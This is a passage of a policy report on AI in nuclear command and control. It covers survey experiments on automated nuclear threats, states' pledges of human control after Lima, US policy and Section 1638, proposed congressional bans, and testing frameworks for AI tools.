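To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version a human would order the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack anyway.

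| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% either way) |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

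In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. The text stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The researchers removed that line from the later experiments because a real system might allow a human override. In those experiments, automation no longer significantly changed the public's willingness to defy the threat.

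The politicians' answers matter most, since people like them would have some say in a real crisis, but those answers only partly fit the theory. Automation is supposed to work by making a threat more believable. The members of Parliament found the automated and human-controlled threats equally believable, yet were more willing to back down when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of that judgment for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The study's design may also have contributed, because each politician answered for both versions, in random order, which makes the contrast more obvious than it would be to a government facing only one.

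Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government might be bluffing, and would have to persuade its opponent that the system was on. Given these limits, the experiments show why leaders might be tempted to use such a system, but not that it would reliably give them an advantage. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience that August, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) themselves call the effects "meaningful but modest" and expect most leaders to reject the idea as too dangerous.

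If even a few leaders might be tempted, a pledge of human control does give up a means of pressure. The theory also implies that inspectors would not need to find an automated system used for blackmail. The threat can only frighten an opponent who knows about it, so the government making it would have to announce that it had abandoned human control. This does not help with a secret system built to guarantee retaliation after the leadership's death, or with AI that quietly influences a human decision, which the Lima sentence does not cover anyway.

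Schwartz and Horowitz want more nuclear powers to sign a binding ban on automated launch and write it into their own laws. They accept that compliance might be impossible to verify, but argue that a formal public commitment would make the consequences of breaking it worse. They also recommend that states threaten sanctions in advance and strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike, since fear of losing those forces is one reason to automate.

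### The record since Lima

Russia has moved closer to the other powers, at least in words. In January 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that it had not made the kind of pledge that the United States, China, Britain and France had. But in its national report to that year's NPT review conference, Russia stated that people's involvement and judgment are decisive in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. This statement describes a practice without committing Russia to keep it. Perimeter, the Soviet system in which a bunker crew could launch after the leadership's death, might well fit the description. Russia also told the United Nations in December 2024 that it opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. Russia is right about the law, although the objection also suits a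 state that wants few constraints.

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he had no assurance from the incoming Trump administration about the statement. In May 2026, that administration said in its report to the review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Stated American policy is therefore still broader than the Lima statement. France referred to the 2022 pledge in its report. China said in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control.

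India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. As of July 2026, it found a "broad but loose consensus" among the other nuclear-armed states, but they had not agreed on definitions or limits on AI tools, and the major nuclear powers were not in active talks on how to apply the principle. The United States and China also declined to join the declaration of the third international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

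At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers.

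Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The broader version would require a human to take part whenever AI helped to select a target, while the narrower one might apply only to the order that starts a campaign.

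Either version covers much more than nuclear weapons, but being "involved" in a decision is less than controlling it. The understanding is also weaker than Lima in form, because no written statement from the Shenzhen talks contained it, so there are no matching sentences to compare or cite later. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

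## What does US law require, and what would the proposed bills add?

The broadest US rule on AI in NC3 is a single sentence in executive policy. Congress has put a narrower principle into law but provided no way to enforce it. The bans members have proposed since 2023 mostly cover launching weapons and choosing targets, rather than the information a president uses to make decisions.

### A policy that a president can change

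The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised that a person would stay "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration's report of May 2026, which the Arms Control Association quotes, keeps "informing" and "executing" but drops "all actions critical to". The change may mean nothing, but the 2022 wording, read strictly, requires a person at every critical step, and the new wording might require only one person somewhere in the process.

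Both sentences describe what the executive branch intends to do. A later president could replace them without a vote in Congress and, since much of nuclear policy is secret, perhaps without telling the public. Senator Ed Markey announced a bill on the subject in 2023. His press release, which the local news site Framingham Source reprinted, described the bill as a safeguard against "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions.

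Pentagon policy on other weapons has already begun to change in this way. Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, Small Wars Journal reported. Neither order needed Congress's approval or changed nuclear policy, but the phrase "any lawful use" makes statutes matter more, because a use that breaks only a policy is still lawful.

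### What Congress enacted in Section 1638

The National Defense Authorization Act sets US defence policy and authorises spending each year. Section 1638 of the act for fiscal year 2025 deals with AI and nuclear deterrence, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section begins with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and so reduce collateral damage, and model how the weapons in the stockpile function. Congress also asks for "particular care" that AI does not make the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

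The section then states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether in the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The section does not define a positive action, but the phrase most naturally means something a person has to do before the process can continue. A missile crew that checks the order and turns its keys is taking positive action, while a crew that merely had the chance to cancel an automatic launch would not be.

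The word "execution" places these actions after the president's decision. Congress took for granted that the president decides, and left out the posture review's word "informing", so the principle does not cover software that informs the president about what is happening. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the measure keeps final authorisation firmly under human control, though the section assumes that control more than it requires it.

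Congress uses a statement of policy to tell officials what it wants, and lawyers may use the statement to interpret other laws. But Section 1638 contains no ban, spending limit, reporting duty or penalty, and the phrase "should not compromise" leaves the Pentagon to judge what counts as a compromise. An official who judged badly would be hard to hold to account. Section 1638's one advantage over the posture review is that no president can repeal it alone.

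### The Block Nuclear Launch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in the House on 26 April 2023. Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate version on 1 May with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. The House bill had 25 co-sponsors, five of them Republicans (FYI, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Buck said military AI could be appropriate for other purposes, but called its use to launch nuclear weapons without a human chain of command "reckless" (Common Dreams, *Bipartisan US Bill Aims to Prevent AI From Launching Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

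The bill works through money. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, no federal funds could go to using an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control, either to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. That is a real prohibition, and it would apply in every fiscal year. The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of two things:

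- the selection and engagement of targets
- the time, location and manner of use

The definition specifies what the person must control, but it doesn't explain "control" or set out what exercising it requires. A president who approved the targets and the timing would seem to meet the definition, however little time or reliable information they had.

The ban has two other limits. It covers money spent "to use" such a system, so the Pentagon could argue that it could still build and test one. It also applies only to an "autonomous weapons system" as Directive 3000.09 defines the term on the day the bill becomes law. The version cited in the bill's findings defines it as a weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Fixing the date would stop a later administration from narrowing the law by editing the directive, but if Congress passed the same text now,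 it would adopt whatever definition the Pentagon's rewrite of the directive had produced by the day of enactment.

In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2024) describes the bill as requiring human oversight of every process that informs or executes a launch. The ban itself is much narrower. The bill's findings quote the posture review's sentence about "informing", but findings only explain why Congress is acting. Guerra also suggests that the United States could pass such a law as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals) with China, without conceding anything on Taiwan. A published statute would be harder to withdraw than a summit readout like the one from Lima, but Beijing would learn no more from it about what the software does.

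LegiScan's record of the House bill (2023) ends with its referral to committee on the day it was introduced, and AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) now lists the bill as defunct. Markey also proposed an amendment based on the bill, according to Fox News. No reintroduction of the bill is known, but its main idea reappeared in 2026.

### The defence acts for 2026 and 2027

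The act for fiscal year 2026 includes a section on AI in nuclear weapons work, but it concerns research. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117*, the section lets the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, support national security AI programmes outside the Energy Department if the agency recovers the full cost and its nuclear security mission does not suffer. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 review of American commitments on human control includes nothing from Congress after Section 1638.

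The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, when it approved its draft for fiscal year 2027 by 18 votes to 9. The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang notes that it would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. The draft would also require military AI and autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon office that would have to test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

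Republicans on the committee accepted this language in the base text, the part of the bill that both parties agreed on before amendments. Liang traces most of it to a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. In her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin credits her AI Guardrails Act with ensuring that a human is "on the switch". She voted against the defence bill as a whole.

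The House committee's version is vaguer and would require the Pentagon to update its directive, taking many of the same issues into account. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the House had passed its bill but the Senate's had only cleared committee. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The launch ban could therefore disappear when the two chambers reconcile their texts.

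Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the most ambitious of the proposals. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch. It also classes NC3 and time-critical decision support as "high-consequence" uses. Before deploying a designated high-consequence system, the Pentagon would have to test it under realistic conditions, document how it fails and prepare a fallback. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or a higher-ranking official would have to approve it in writing. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice.

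CSR is not known to have endorsed, drafted or commented on any of these measures. The Council for a Livable World, which endorsed the 2023 bill, is a different organisation. One part of the Senate committee's draft, from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, comes close to the concerns of CSR's Caroline Baxter. It would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects the "maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills".

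### An AI that advises and a president who decides

Suppose software combines satellite and radar data, reports that an attack is under way, and ranks four responses that human planners prepared years earlier. The president chooses the top-ranked one and reads out the code, and crews carry out the order. The texts differ in whether they cover the software's role.

| Text | Status | Does it reach the software's advice? |
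|---|---|---|
| Posture review (2022) and restatement (2026) | Executive policy | Yes, through "informing", though one reviewing officer might be enough |
| Section 1638 | Law, but only a statement of policy | Hardly; it protects the steps after the decision |
| Block Nuclear Launch Act | Defunct | Probably not; the software advises and is not an autonomous weapon |
| Senate committee draft for 2027 | Not law as of October 2026 | The launch ban does not; the general rules on supervision might |
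| Gillibrand's bill | Introduced in June 2026 | Yes, if the Pentagon designates it as high-consequence |

Gillibrand's bill is unclear about which NC3 tools would face extra checks. Its definition of high-consequence uses includes NC3, but the list of categories that the defense secretary must designate includes only nuclear targeting and launch. A secretary who wanted to avoid the extra checks might argue that an attack-assessment tool was not on the list. The ban on selecting targets is also unclear. Ranking four existing plans may not count as selection, but drafting a fifth with its own list of targets probably would.

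If the bill did apply, it would require much more than a human decision-maker's signature. That person would need training in how the system fails, access to the basis for its recommendations as far as this is technically feasible, and the "authority and practical ability" to override it. These requirements come close to the information and authority that meaningful human control is supposed to provide, but they leave out time, which no Pentagon procedure can guarantee when a missile is on its way. It is also unclear how the Pentagon would get a president to take the training.

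### Testing the system instead of banning a use

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by an AI policy fellow, holds that Section 1638 leaves problems that a human in the loop cannot solve. NC3 has over 200 components, and simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors. The memo proposes that STRATCOM, the NNSA and three Pentagon bodies write a common standard for assessing AI before it enters the system. The standard would include three kinds of test. The first would measure how often a model invents information when given data like those it would handle in service, even if those data are secret. The second would check whether operators defer to the model when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. In the third, testers would attack the system and observe how the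 software and its operators react.

The test with tired operators is the most useful of these because it measures automation bias directly, whereas lawmakers writing a statute can only assume that people will resist that bias. But the memo doesn't define a passing result. It also gives STRATCOM a leading role in applying the framework, although STRATCOM is the command that wants the tools. The memo also recommends adding the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, to the council that oversees the nuclear arsenal, which would add technical knowledge but no one from outside the Pentagon.

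The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fail-safe reviews would examine the whole command system, including components already in use. They are better suited to finding faults that arise between components, such as one model feeding two supposedly independent assessments. Each nuclear-armed state could conduct its own review without showing the results to rivals. This secrecy makes reviews easier to accept than inspections, but it gives other governments little reason to believe that a review was thorough.

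Supporters of both approaches can argue that a rigid statute might block software that makes war less likely. The Federation's memo accepts that AI in early warning could give leaders more time. This objection is weak against the 2023 bill and the Senate draft's launch ban, since neither would forbid a better missile detector. It is stronger against Gillibrand's ban on target selection, because her bill uses a broad definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make recommendations towards goals set by people. The ban might therefore rule out planning software that finds targets with fewer civilians nearby, a benefit Congress had in mind when it mentioned collateral damage in Section 1638. Her testing and approval rules mostly avoid this problem, because they let the Pentagon use a tool after showing how it performs and fails. They would make much of what the memo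 recommends a legal duty, with notice to Congress.
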